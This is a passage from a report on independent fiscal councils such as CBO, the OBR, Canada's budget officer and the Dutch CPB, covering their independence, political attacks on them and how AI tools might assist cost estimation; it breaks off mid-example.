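In January 2022, the OECD reported on how countries had applied the principles. It found that they were widely applied, several countries had changed their laws to fit them better, and the most progress had been on access to information and external evaluation. It lacked good evidence on whether councils communicated effectively and on how much money they needed for a given set of tasks. The OECD was judging its own standard, partly from survey answers, so its finding that the standard remains relevant is weaker evidence than an outside assessment would be. The next report is due in 2027.

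The OECD also has an index of independence. Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues (2024), in *Independent fiscal institutions*, a paper on lessons for Latin America, updated it with data from a 2020 survey. The score is an average of four parts:

independence = (leadership + law and finance + operations + access and transparency) ÷ 4

Each part is itself an average of four features, so each feature counts for about one-sixteenth of the total. Leadership, for example, covers appointment on merit, a defined term, pay, and whether different branches of government share in the appointment. A legal right to information has roughly the same weight as having a website, which is one of the four features under operations.

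Caldera Sánchez and colleagues used a statistical method to sort 41 bodies into four groups with similar tasks and staff numbers. The first group contains small councils that mainly check whether the government is following its fiscal rules. The second contains parliamentary budget offices such as CBO. The third contains medium-sized councils that check the rules and also cost policies, though not in an official role. The fourth contains the official forecasters: the OBR, the Scottish Fiscal Commission and the Belgian and Dutch planning bureaus.

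The official forecasters had the highest average score overall and on each of the four parts. Their biggest lead was in law and finance, where most institutions are weak. Only 14% of all the institutions had multi-year funding guaranteed by law, 54% had their own guaranteed budget line, and 41% had full control over their recruitment spending. But there are only four official forecasters, and scores varied widely within every group, so producing the official forecast does not guarantee independence.

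A score based mainly on formal rules cannot show whether a government follows them. The four groups scored about the same on access and transparency, yet Caldera Sánchez and colleagues report that most councils struggle to get information on time. Spain's council, AIReF, has a statute that is hard to amend and a legal right to data, but public bodies still refused or delayed some of its requests. In 2016 AIReF filed a legal claim against the central government, which then dropped a rule that required AIReF to send its requests through an intermediary and let officials withhold "auxiliary" information.

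Formal rules can also make a body look weaker than it is in practice. The speaker of South Korea's National Assembly can dismiss the head of its budget office, who has no fixed term. To limit the speaker's influence, the Assembly set up a committee that gives both the ruling party and the opposition a say in the appointment.

Caldera Sánchez and colleagues also found that average scores were higher on questions about a council's creation than about later stages of its work. They suggest that legislators can write good rules at the start with little effort from the council, but the council has to win over the press and parliament later. Those later stages went very differently in Hungary, Canada and the Netherlands.

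### Hungary: a council without staff

Hungary's first Fiscal Council started work in 2009. Its chairman, George Kopits, had worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its economists made their own forecasts and estimated the cost of bills. In 2010 the council criticised the budget plans of Viktor Orbán's new government. At the end of that year parliament, where Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats, removed nearly all of the council's funding, and the staff lost their jobs.

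A council still exists, but its members are now the head of the state audit office, the governor of the central bank and a chair whom the country's president appoints. Under the constitution that took effect in 2012, parliament needs the council's consent to pass a budget. Few fiscal councils have that much formal power, but this one has few analysts to advise its members on whether to consent. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues list it with three staff and a budget of about $456,000 in 2021, and they include neither forecasts nor policy costings among its functions.

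Better drafting might have made the first council harder to dismantle. Multi-year funding, for instance, would have forced the government to repeal a commitment openly instead of leaving the money out of the next budget. But a party with two-thirds of the seats could have repealed that too. The council was less than two years old and had no powerful defender in the governing party. CBO had such a defender in 1981, when a Republican Senate chairman protected its director from a Republican administration. The need for such defenders is probably why the OECD puts cross-party support first among its principles, although no law can create that support.

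### Canada: a right to information that departments ignored

Canada's parliament created the Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006, after years of inaccurate government forecasts. The law entitled the officer to "free and timely access" to departments' financial and economic data, with some exceptions. It also made the officer part of the Library of Parliament, so the first officer, Kevin Page, answered to the librarian.

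In March 2012 the government announced cuts of C$5.2 billion to its operating budget. Page asked departments how they would make the cuts, and most refused to tell him, according to Global News' *Federal Court dodges direct ruling on Page*. Opposition leader Thomas Mulcair then asked Page whether the savings were achievable. Ministers had already claimed that Page was exceeding his powers, so he asked the Federal Court whether the law let him do this analysis and request the departments' plans for staff cuts.

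The speakers of both chambers and the Attorney General argued that only Parliament could answer the question. In the Federal Court's *Page v. Mulcair* (2013), Justice Sean Harrington disagreed. He held that the law was meant to shield individual members from "the will of the majority". He wrote that the majority had to pass a new law to abolish the post or narrow its duties, and could not ignore the existing law until it did.

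But Harrington did not answer Page's questions, because Page had never asked a department for data on Mulcair's behalf and there was no refusal for the court to judge. The ruling came 13 months after the budget, and Page got no data from it, though it established that a budget officer could go to court.

Page's interim successor, Sonia L'Heureux, then made the formal request that the case had lacked. She reported that most departments and agencies had not fully complied by her first deadline (L'Heureux 2013, *Statement by Sonia L'Heureux, Parliamentary Budget Officer (interim)*). The speakers told her to write again, and a second deadline passed on 19 July. In September, Mulcair (2013) wrote to the next officer, Jean-Denis Fréchette, insisting that he could go to court on behalf of individual members.

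Parliament strengthened the law in 2017. According to the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *5-Year legislative review of the PBO provisions* (2022), the officer became independent of the library and gained a right to almost any kind of information, including from state-owned companies. If a department refuses a request, the officer can notify the speakers or a committee, who may act. By 2022 no officer had notified the speakers of a refusal, perhaps because relations had improved or because the speakers had achieved so little in 2013.

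The law still prevents the budget officer from getting individual tax records from the tax authority, although finance ministries can use them to design policy. The officer's staff must instead formally become employees of the national statistics agency and use the data there. This gives them some access, but the ministry whose figures they check has better access.

The OECD published the first external review of the office in February 2026. It found that the office was widely seen as non-partisan, credible and effective, and aligned strongly with the principles. However, limited access to tax data and informal arrangements with departments still slowed its work. Canada's experience suggests that a legal right to information needs a deadline and someone willing to enforce it, since in 2013 the officer had to spend months asking departments for data they already had.

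### The Netherlands: parties that volunteer

The Dutch forecasting office, CPB, dates from 1945. Since 1986 it has also costed parties' programmes before elections. Each participating party sends CPB a detailed list of its measures, and CPB estimates their effects on the public finances and the economy, using the same baseline for every party. It publishes the results together so voters can compare them.

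No law makes parties take part, but they may do so because refusing looks suspicious. Suppose programmes cost anything from zero to €40 billion, with every amount equally likely, and voters assume that a party that refuses has an average programme, costing €20 billion. Every party with a cheaper programme then gains by submitting it. Once they do, voters can infer that the remaining programmes cost between €20 billion and €40 billion, or €30 billion on average. Parties below €30 billion then gain by submitting theirs, and this continues until only the most expensive programmes are missing.

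Voluntary costing puts pressure on parties that want a reputation for responsible budgeting, but not on a party whose supporters don't care what its programme costs. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom did not submit its programme for costing before the 2023 election and won the most seats.

Costing whole programmes also takes a large staff. According to Caldera Sánchez and colleagues, CPB had 122 staff in 2020 and a budget of $16.8 million, more than four times the OBR's. Only 4 of the 35 national bodies that the OECD assessed in 2024 costed election proposals. Although he once ran CPB, Van Geest advised against giving the OBR this job. British parties would also lack the decades of practice that Dutch parties have had.

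Canada added a similar service in 2017, but parties there submit individual proposals. The budget officer publishes a costing only after the party has announced the proposal, so a party can get an estimate, drop the idea if it looks too expensive, and never reveal the figure. That probably makes parties more willing to ask for estimates, but voters learn less about what a whole programme would cost.

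The Canadian law also requires a minister to authorise a department's help with election costings, which is awkward because most ministers are themselves candidates. In its 2022 review, the Parliamentary Budget Officer proposed leaving the decision to the department's senior official. Parties have more reason to submit honest plans if their opponents cannot influence how officials treat them.

### Whether councils change what governments do

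Three countries cannot show what councils achieve on average, so economists compare many. A typical study estimates an equation of this kind:

forecast error = a + b × council + effects of other differences between countries

"Council" is 1 if the country has a fiscal council and 0 if it doesn't. If a positive error means the government was too optimistic about its budget, a negative *b* means that countries with councils were less optimistic. Studies of fiscal rules replace the forecast error with a measure of compliance.

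Caldera Sánchez and colleagues summarise the results, which mostly favour councils. In a 2018 IMF paper, Beetsma and colleagues found that EU countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules. In a 2014 IMF paper, Debrun and Kinda found better budget results only where the council was well designed. The features that mattered included independence, a visible role in public debate, a duty to monitor fiscal rules, and a role in producing or assessing the official economic forecasts. Capraru and colleagues, writing for Romania's fiscal council, linked councils in the EU to smaller deficits and, in a later study, to a lower risk of government default.

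The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. A council that reduces forecast errors by 0.1% of GDP would be a good use of a small budget but would hardly change a country's debt. A reduction of 1% of GDP a year would be more valuable than almost any other budget reform.

The results may also reflect which countries chose to create councils. Suppose there are 20 countries and councils have no effect at all. Ten careful governments are too optimistic by 0.3% of GDP, and ten careless ones by 1.1%. Eight of the careful countries have a council, but only two of the careless ones do. The average errors are:

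with a council: (8 × 0.3 + 2 × 1.1) ÷ 10 = 0.46% of GDP

without one: (2 × 0.3 + 8 × 1.1) ÷ 10 = 0.94% of GDP

Countries with councils would seem to forecast twice as well, even though the councils did nothing. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as debt or income, but a government's willingness to restrain itself is hard to measure.

Comparing each country with its own past removes differences between countries that stay the same over time, such as a long tradition of cautious budgeting. But many countries created councils after the 2008 financial crisis, when their forecasts had just been badly wrong, so their next forecasts would probably have been better even without a council. A new government might also have set up a council and tightened the budget at the same time, in which case the council would get credit for the effects of both.

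European law offers a somewhat better test because it obliged some governments to create councils they might not have chosen. Spain set up AIReF in 2013 under EU rules, while running large deficits. The obligation weakens the link between wanting discipline and having a council, but governments could still decide how strong to make it. Debrun and Kinda found that only well-designed councils are associated with better results. Their finding has the same problem as the simple comparison, because a government that intends to follow its fiscal rules has less to fear from a strong council.

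Even a forecaster's own record can take a long time to reveal bias. Cameron (2022), in *How can independent fiscal institutions make the most of assessing past economic*, forecasts, warns that conceptual and practical problems limit what councils can learn from past errors. For example, if budget forecasts miss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2% of GDP, the average of ten independent yearly errors has a standard error of:

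2 ÷ √10 = 0.63% of GDP

A government whose forecasts were too optimistic by an average of 0.5% of GDP could easily pass for an honest one after a decade. Pooling forecasts from many countries gives more data, but a shock such as the pandemic hits most of them at once, so the errors are not independent.

Taken together, the studies make it more likely than not that a strong council modestly reduces optimism in official forecasts. This is plausible because ministers have less to gain from an inflated forecast if they expect an independent body to publish a rival one. There is much less reason to believe that a council that exists only on paper would have the same effect, and Hungary's experience is a strong reason to doubt it.

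### European standards and pressure by delay

In 2022 the network of EU fiscal councils called for minimum standards covering councils' mandates, resources, access to information and protection from political pressure, as well as governments' duty to "comply or explain". The EU wrote similar requirements into law in April 2024 with Directive 2024/1265. The directive requires member states to appoint council members for their expertise through transparent procedures, to give councils stable resources and timely information, and to have outsiders evaluate them regularly. A government that rejects certain assessments by its council must explain why in public. Member states had until the end of 2025 to put the directive into national law.

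Unlike the OECD principles, the directive is binding. If an EU government cut off its council's funding as Hungary did in 2010, the European Commission could take it to court. But the case might last years, and a council can lose its staff in a few months. In December 2025, the Commission published a report on the capacity and tasks of EU councils, along with a *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

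Governments can also weaken a council by delaying the appointment of a permanent head. Canada's office ranks first in the OECD's 2024 Fiscal Advocacy Index, which adds a council's analysis, communications and public impact to an updated measure of independence. In September 2025 the government appointed Jason Jacques as interim budget officer. He soon called the country's fiscal path "unsustainable". The opposition Conservatives wanted him appointed permanently and claimed that the governing Liberals were keeping him on a "short leash", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OECD criticizes Ottawa over persistent delays in appointing new budget officer* (2026).

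A rival party made that accusation, and it does not prove that the government meant to silence him. But an interim officer who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid offending the people who will fill it. Days before Jacques's term was to end in March 2026, the government had still not named a successor, according to The Canadian Press' *OECD criticizes Ottawa over ‘persistent delays’ in appointing new budget officer* (2026). Annette Ryan has since taken the post.

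In its review, the OECD recommended that Canada legislate for timely appointments, end reappointment and require cross-party backing for interim officers. Without reappointment, no officer would have to please the government to get a second term. Portugal and Slovakia have gone further on appointments by requiring more than a simple majority in parliament, according to Caldera Sánchez and colleagues. That makes it harder for a government to install an ally, but it also lets more people block a candidate. A deadlock of this kind caused CBO's long vacancy in the late 1980s, so a law that requires wider agreement also needs to specify who runs the office until the parties agree.

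## Whether politicians and voters trust the numbers

A senator can trust a cost estimate in several senses. She may believe the bill will cost about that much. She may use the figure in a speech because it helps her side. Or she may accept it as the figure that counts when the Senate applies its budget rules, whatever she privately thinks of it.

Politicians can use an estimate they doubt. In February 2021 CBO estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. Bernie Sanders, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee and supported the increase, said he found it hard to understand how CBO had reached that conclusion. But he welcomed the estimate and used it to argue for reconciliation, because a measure with a large effect on the budget had a better chance of qualifying. The parliamentarian later advised that the increase did not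 qualify.

The Republican senator Chuck Grassley once said that CBO "is God" on Capitol Hill because its word decides whether policies survive, according to Marketplace's *How the CBO became "God" in Washington's budget battles*. He was describing members' acceptance of CBO's figures, which has a practical basis, since a spending limit works only if everyone measures bills in the same way. A member who thinks CBO overstates the cost of her party's bills by a tenth may still prefer its figures to a system in which the majority picks its own, because she expects to be in the minority one day. A majority has less reason to accept CBO's figures if it thinks it can choose its own now without suffering for it later.

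### Surveys of legislators and voters

There is little direct evidence about what legislators believe. The most relevant research is two decades old and concerns the non-partisan research offices that serve American state legislatures. *Policy Analysis for What?* (Hird, 2005) compared these offices' influence on legislators in 19 states. For a book published the same year, Hird analysed the offices in all 50 states and surveyed 800 legislators, according to the bookseller Woodslane. A scholarly review, *Power, Knowledge, and Politics* (2006), called the book the first systematic study of such offices.

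Three organisations that serve state officials ran a separate survey in 2002 on where legislators get their information. State and Federal Communications (2011) reported that the two surveys approached the question differently but ranked the sources in the same order, with interest groups and lobbyists eighth. That agreement makes the ranking more credible, but the ranking is closer to a measure of which sources legislators use than of which they believe. A legislator may call the research office first because it is free and answers quickly, and she may not like to say in a survey how much she relies on lobbyists.

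More recent evidence covers independent non-profit research groups, which do not work for legislatures. Their association, GRA, reported a survey in which 39% of respondents listed a left-leaning organisation, 26% a right-leaning one and 22% one of GRA's own members. Asked whose research they trusted most on particular topics, respondents put GRA's members first in 10 of 13. Democrats put them first in eight topics and Republicans in only four, though Republicans put conservative state groups first in just one. GRA has an interest in these results, but they show that a question's wording can greatly change the answers. Voters could respond very differently if asked whether they trust CBO in general than if asked about its estimate of a tax bill.

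Researchers have published few surveys asking congressional staff whether they believe CBO's estimates, and pollsters seldom ask voters about CBO or the OBR. Many voters probably don't know what either office does, so a poll of the general public would partly measure trust in government.

An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could describe the same tax cut to three randomly chosen groups, telling one nothing about the cost, another that it would cost $3 trillion, and the third that it would cost $3 trillion according to CBO. The difference in support between the last two groups would measure the effect of CBO's name. Comparing Republicans with Democrats would show whether the name affects people who already like the bill. Few such experiments have tested official cost figures, so it is unclear whether a score changes many voters' minds.

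Voters also get much of their information about scores from news reports, which can mislead them. *Inside the CBO score that became ammo for both sides*, a 2025 Fox Business article, said CBO's usual method assumes that people do not change their behaviour when a policy changes. CBO's conventional estimates do allow for such changes, so a reader who dismissed the score for that reason would be mistaken.

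### Attacks on CBO since 1995

When Republicans took control of both chambers in 1995, they replaced CBO's director and complained that its estimates ignored the growth that tax cuts would produce. They argued more from economic theory than from any record of errors, and the two Budget Committees held a joint hearing on the issue that January. Congress still expanded CBO's duties in March, requiring it to estimate the costs that bills would impose on states, local governments and businesses.

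By the end of the year Republicans were insisting on CBO's figures. President Clinton wanted to use his own budget office's forecasts, which were more optimistic and made the budget easier to balance. In November, after a government shutdown, he signed a funding law that committed both sides to a balanced budget by 2002 as estimated by CBO. In January 1996 he produced a plan that met this test, accepting CBO's forecasts as the measure without coming to prefer them.

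Democrats have also attacked CBO over its analysis of their own bills. In July 2009 its director, Douglas Elmendorf, told senators that the Democratic health bills would not slow the growth of federal health spending. Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, suggested that Elmendorf run for Congress, a remark that included no evidence that the analysis was wrong. Democrats left CBO's powers alone and revised their legislation until CBO estimated that it would reduce deficits.

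Attacks on CBO went further in 2017. In March, CBO estimated that a Republican bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act would leave 24 million more people uninsured in 2026 and reduce deficits by $337 billion. White House officials said CBO's coverage estimates were unreliable and pointed out that it had greatly overestimated enrolment in the insurance marketplaces. But CBO had already lowered its enrolment forecasts before it scored the new bill.

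The House passed a revised version on 4 May without waiting for a new estimate. Its leaders then held the bill back from the Senate until CBO could confirm that it saved enough to qualify for reconciliation. Republicans who had dismissed CBO's coverage figures therefore needed its deficit estimate, which put the savings at $119 billion.

In July Representative Morgan Griffith, a Republican, proposed abolishing the CBO division that writes cost estimates, along with its 89 jobs. The House rejected his amendment by 309 votes to 116, and fewer than half of the chamber's Republicans voted for it.

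During the debate over the 2025 tax and health law, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called CBO "partisan and political", as Fox Business reported. Russell Vought, the president's budget director, complained that CBO's baseline was artificial because it treated expiring tax cuts less generously than expiring spending. But Congress wrote the baseline rules, so they are poor evidence that CBO is partisan.

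Leavitt preferred projections from White House economists, who expected the bill to make the economy 4.6% to 4.9% larger. The White House also said the bill would not add to the deficit. Even the Tax Foundation, which is sympathetic to lower taxes, estimated that it would add $2.9 trillion over ten years after allowing for economic growth, about 15% less than CBO's conventional estimate of $3.4 trillion.

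*Scoring the Scorekeepers*, by Open the Books, a group outside government, accuses CBO of bias. It says CBO costs taxpayers "close to $100 million a year" and shields its staff from transparency laws. But CBO's budget is about $75 million, and Congress, not CBO, exempted congressional offices from the main freedom of information law.

Congress did not cut CBO's money after the dispute. Swagel told Congress that his request of $75.8 million for 2026 was $5.8 million above the previous year's funding, and Swagel later described a request of $76.3 million for 2027 as an increase of $1.5 million. These figures imply:

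2025: $75.8 million − $5.8 million = $70.0 million

2026: $76.3 million − $1.5 million = $74.8 million

That is an increase of about 7%. Funding for the operations of the whole legislative branch rose by 5.6%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). Congress approved the funding in November 2025, four months after the tax law. More than half of CBO's increase was for cybersecurity, so it was hardly a reward, but the majority could have used the appropriation to punish CBO and did not.

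The same majority has been much harsher towards the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and can sue an administration that withholds money Congress has approved. House members tried to cut GAO's budget nearly in half in 2025, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama*. That attempt failed, but in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut the budget by 25%, Roll Call reported. The bill would also stop GAO from suing without Congress's approval. Committee members considered 18 amendments, several about GAO and none about CBO. GAO has probably been treated more harshly because it can sue the administration, a power CBO doesn't have.

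### The 2026 measures to remove the director and rename the office

On 15 January 2026 Representative Cory Mills, a Republican, introduced two measures against CBO. His one-sentence resolution, *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), would dismiss Swagel immediately and gives no reason. His bill, *To redesignate the Congressional Budget Office as the "China Budget Office"* (2026), would change the office's name wherever it appears in federal law.

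*Congressman Cory Mills Introduces the "China Budget Act"* (2026), a press release from Mills' office, alleges that "corrupt analysis" obstructed the 2017 and 2025 tax cuts, that CBO underestimated the cost of the Affordable Care Act and the "Green New Deal" by billions, and that CBO helps China by making it harder to invest in the armed forces. The release cites no estimates or documents. Both tax cuts became law, and the Green New Deal was never enacted. The 2022 energy tax credits would have been a better example, because CBO and JCT badly underestimated their cost.

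He also complained that Congress cannot audit CBO's decisions, and said the legislation "forces transparency". But the renaming bill would not make CBO publish any code or data, and it would leave the office's powers and funding unchanged. The resolution would have removed Swagel without the Senate's agreement, but the House's Republican majority did not take it up. Neither measure had left the Budget Committee by June 2026, according to BillTrack50 and PolicySoup's *H.R. 7113 (119th) Congressional Activities*. BillTrack50 listed Mills as the resolution's only sponsor.

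A government department can do more damage by refusing to talk to CBO. The Pentagon office in charge of Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, turned down repeated requests for a briefing, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Declined To Brief CBO On Golden Dome*. The head of that office meanwhile criticised independent cost estimates for having nothing to do with what the office was building, but if that is true, it is partly because the office would not brief CBO.

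### The breach of CBO's email

Members also have to trust CBO to keep secrets. Committees send it unpublished drafts and ask what different versions would cost. Those requests could reveal which benefits a party was prepared to cut before its leaders had told their own members. A leak could hurt the party badly even if every estimate was accurate.

House Budget Committee chair Jodey Arrington blamed an unnamed "foreign actor" for the autumn 2025 breach of CBO's email, according to The Record's *CBO director testifies that hackers have been expelled from email systems* (2025). Senate security officials warned that the hackers might have seen emails between CBO and Senate offices and could use them to write convincing fraudulent messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *Congressional Budget Office Hit by Cyberattack During Shutdown*.

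Some members reportedly avoided contacting CBO in the following week. On 18 November Swagel told the Budget Committee that CBO had removed the hackers and had seen no further unauthorised access. He offered to say more in private once the investigation had progressed, and nobody at the hearing pressed him.

Congress gave CBO $2.75 million more for cybersecurity in 2026 than the office had first requested. The extra money did not cover the whole cost, and Swagel still expected the office to lose six positions. If output fell in proportion to staff, CBO would produce about 21 fewer cost estimates a year.

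Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the hackers altered an estimate, so the breach is no reason to doubt CBO's figures. But the figures could get worse if the breach led committees to stop sending early drafts, because analysts would have less time with each bill and fewer chances to ask what the drafters meant. In April 2026 Swagel told senators that CBO was still getting far more requests than it could meet. That suggests most members kept asking for estimates, though it does not show whether they were as open in their emails as before.

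### Whether acceptance has weakened

Both parties continued to share a scorekeeper after attacks on it grew harsher. In 2023 Patty Murray, a Democratic senator, and Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, gave CBO director Phillip Swagel another term, according to ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel's Term as Budget Office Director* (2023). Deseret News' *Blake Moore highlights Senate's role in budgetary chaos* (2024) reports that Moore, a Republican on the House Budget Committee, spoke of CBO's "critical role" and asked why it no longer published three baselines a year, which suggests that he saw some value in the figures.

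Cross-party acceptance has probably weakened in one respect. In 2025 Republicans changed the baseline for their own bill and got what they wanted, so the next majority has less reason to hold back from doing the same. They left CBO's analysts in place but showed that a majority can still choose a more convenient total. The insults are weaker evidence, because politicians have often attacked CBO and then gone on using it. It is unknown whether Republican members privately believe its estimates less than they did in 1995.

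Regular surveys of congressional staff could help answer that. Researchers would need to ask staff separately whether they believe a particular estimate, whether they have quoted it, and whether they would want the budget rules to rely on it if their party were in the minority. With random samples of 400 staff from each party, researchers could probably detect a fall of ten percentage points between one survey and the next. They could also count how often Congress enforces its budget rules with figures from somewhere other than CBO or JCT.

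The choice of the next director will provide evidence sooner. Swagel announced in November 2026 that he would retire in January, when his term ends. Tim Kaine and Brendan Boyle, the incoming Democratic chairs of the Budget Committees, will vet candidates and recommend one, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers, so they can fill the post without a Republican vote.

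A dispute over who should lead GAO shows how an agency could lose one party's trust. In December 2026 a Senate committee voted 8 to 7 along party lines to approve President Trump's nominee, a senior official from the White House budget office. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party sees the leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss" (FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). If senior Republicans publicly support the Democrats' choice to lead CBO, or a later Republican majority keeps that person in the job, that would be good evidence that both parties still accept CBO.

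## How artificial intelligence is used in policy scoring today

Swagel's successor as CBO director will inherit a growing backlog. CBO had 395 cost estimates pending in the autumn of 2026, 40% more than six months earlier (Bureaucracy Times, *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months*, 2026). The backlog grew even though analysts finished more estimates in the third quarter than in the second. CBO published 263 estimates in the first quarter (CBO, 2026). At that pace, it would need four and a half months to clear the backlog, even if committees approved nothing new.

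In April Senator Jon Husted asked Swagel what artificial intelligence could do for CBO. Swagel said he hoped AI tools would "let us get deeper into the backlog", Roll Call reported. How much they could help depends on which bills are waiting. The March queue included one on Medicare coverage of tests that screen for many cancers at once, and one to lift restrictions on a parcel of land in Paducah, Kentucky. An analyst can probably estimate the Paducah bill quickly, but the Medicare bill requires a forecast of how many people would take the tests and what the tests would cost. If AI helped only with bills like the Paducah one, the queue would shrink, but committees might wait as long as before for the hard estimates.

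CBO's spending on AI so far is probably modest. For 2027, Swagel requested $11.4 million for everything other than staff, including AI platforms, cybersecurity, software and commercial data. He gave no separate figure for AI, but all of CBO's information technology would cost only about $8.9 million. He also told Congress that CBO had initial AI strategies and governance frameworks and was developing fuller ones. CBO needs clear rules because it holds confidential tax data and committees' unpublished drafts, and an analyst who pasted either into a public chatbot would be disclosing it to a private company.

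The budget request does not specify which tasks CBO would give to AI. The most likely tool is a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text or code on request. It could translate a bill into inputs for a conventional model, write the whole estimate, or search an analyst's estimate for errors. Its mistakes would be easier to catch in some of these tasks than in others.

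### Turning a bill into inputs

Scorekeepers already use computers to estimate the effects of many tax and benefit changes. A microsimulation model applies tax and benefit rules to a sample of households and adds up the results. PolicyEngine is an open-source model of this kind for the United States and the United Kingdom. Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues described it in *policyengine*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Open Source Software*. The American version covers federal income taxes on individuals, major benefit programmes and some state income taxes, according to Digital Government Hub.

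Suppose a bill raises the standard deduction, the amount most Americans subtract from their income before working out their tax, to $20,000 for single people. In 2026 they can deduct $16,100. A single person who earns $60,000 pays 12% on her last few thousand dollars, so the bill would save her:

($20,000 − $16,100) × 12% = $468

If she represents 2,000 similar people, the program adds $936,000 to the cost of the bill. It repeats the calculation for every household in the survey. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and anyone can rerun the program.

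Before this calculation, the language model would choose which numbers to change. One of PolicyEngine's promotional examples starts with the question "What if we raised the standard deduction to $20,000?" and returns a cost of $80 billion. But the question does not specify whose deduction would change, and married couples can already deduct $32,200. If a language model wrongly entered $20,000 for everyone, a couple earning $80,000 would pay $1,464 more, about three times what the single person saves. Single taxpayers do not outnumber couples by three to one, so the microsimulation model would probably show a tax increase instead of a tax cut, even though its arithmetic was correct.

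A tax specialist could catch that mistake in seconds by reading the list of changed numbers. An omission is harder to catch, because a clause the language model skipped would not appear on the list. Reviewers would need a separate record of everything the bill changes. A tool from RAND, a research organisation, could help by mapping a bill's edits onto a network of the laws they affect. RAND used it to trace the 634 edits that the 2025 tax and health law made across 20 titles of federal law. A reviewer could use such a map to check whether each edit needed a change in the model.

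Mistakes can also enter through the rule-based part. PolicyEngine says its American model contains more than 95,000 parameters, such as tax rates and income limits, so an error rate of one in a thousand would leave about 95 of them wrong. Outsiders can look for errors because the code is public, but most users will not. The survey data can mislead too, although PolicyEngine adjusts them to match totals from official records. The developers tell users to treat the results as estimates and check them against their own rough calculations.

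Some of this work is easier to test than a cost estimate, because the tax a household owes has a right answer. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, a 2025 paper on software for preparing tax returns, makes use of this in four tasks that require a language model to turn federal tax rules into working code. The tasks cover the basic income tax, the earned income tax credit for low-paid workers, the credits for children and other dependants, and a credit for college costs. In one version, the model reasons through the rules first and writes the code in a second step. The tests used models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, which are now more than two years old.

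*PolicyBench v2* (Ghenis, 2026) describes a broader test, in which five language models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 invented households. The models calculate 14 outputs for each household, including income tax, food assistance and Medicaid, once from memory and once with access to PolicyEngine. This makes 7,000 answers for each method. PolicyEngine also supplies the correct answers, so the test can measure whether a language model uses the tool properly, but not whether the tool is right. If PolicyEngine's rules contained an error, an answer that repeated it would be marked correct.

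PolicyEngine's developers have also tried to automate more of the process, using one AI agent to fetch data, another to write the analysis code and a third to draft the report. PolicyEngine (2025) found that the agents did better at showing who gains and loses from a policy than at handling interactions between benefits. Those interactions can change a score considerably. For example, a family that receives a larger cash benefit may lose some housing support, which offsets part of the cost to the government.

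This design also leaves most of the hard judgements to people. PolicyEngine can apply the rules for a health insurance credit, but those rules don't determine how many immigrants would have signed up if section 71301 had not passed. A model of household taxes and benefits also can't score a bill about a parcel of land in Paducah. There may be no suitable model for many of the bills in CBO's queue.

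### Writing the whole estimate

A language model could instead read the bill and produce the finished estimate, with a figure for each year and a written explanation. It would have to interpret the text, choose the baseline, predict what agencies will do, count the people affected and guess how they will respond. It could misread a clause, use an out-of-date baseline or cite a statistic that does not exist, and the total could still look believable.

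Reviewers could check the citations and repeat the arithmetic, but they would find it much harder to check why the estimate assumes, say, that 60% of eligible people will apply. Although a human analyst's judgement is also hard to check, her colleagues can question her and look at her working files. A language model will also generate an explanation, but it may not match how the model produced the figure. This is less of a problem if the model writes its assumptions into a program and runs it, because reviewers can then change the 60% and see how the estimate changes. They still need evidence that 60% was a sensible choice.

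In Britain, government departments draft the costings, so officials could use a language model before the OBR saw any figures. The OBR has a legal right to ask them for an explanation, but it would need to know AI was involved to ask the right questions.

The case for this design depends heavily on whether language models can predict behaviour. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a useful way to measure that. Researchers train a conventional statistical model on more and more data about real people until it predicts as well as the language model does:

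error of a model trained on *n* observations = error of the language model

*n* is the amount of human data the language model can replace in that subject. It could be large for one kind of behaviour and close to zero for another.

This measure suggests where AI might be useful to a scorekeeper. For the 2020 bill on education benefits for the armed forces, CBO had very little evidence when it estimated that 75% of eligible people would pay in. A language model worth even 500 survey responses might have improved that estimate. The same model would have added almost nothing to CBO's work on people who overstate their income to get health insurance subsidies, because CBO already had records covering millions of enrollees. But researchers need human data to measure *n*, so they can't measure it directly for a new policy that nobody has experienced.

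Other researchers have had language models design taxes for simulated economies. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model proposed tax rates, observed how simulated workers responded and tried again. Its final schedule raised social welfare, a measure of the workers' overall well-being, by 93% compared with the actual American schedule. A standard method from the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from how strongly people's incomes respond to them, raised it by 114%. In *TaxAgent* (2025), by contrast, a language model's schedule outperformed Saez's method and two other tax systems.

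Both results could be correct, since each comes from a different artificial economy. They show that a language model can search for a good policy when it gets quick feedback, but a scorekeeper like CBO has to predict how real people will respond to a particular bill, rather than recommend tax schedules. A welfare gain of 93% among simulated workers is hardly any evidence of how much revenue a real tax would raise.

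Researchers also cannot simply test a language model on old bills. If they asked one for the cost of the 2025 tax law, it might answer $3.4 trillion because it had read CBO's estimate during training. They would need bills whose scores the model could not have seen, such as bills first scored after it was trained.

### Searching for errors

CBO could also leave the estimate to its analysts and use a language model to look for mistakes. The model could check whether the yearly figures match the total, whether two sections use different enrolment numbers, and whether the estimate omits a provision of the bill. It could also run rough checks like the earlier one on section 71301 and flag any odd result for the analyst to explain.

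A false alarm does little damage here, since the analyst can look into it and leave the estimate alone. The main cost is her time. Suppose 5% of CBO's 975 annual estimates contain a serious error, and the language model flags 80% of those but also 10% of the sound ones:

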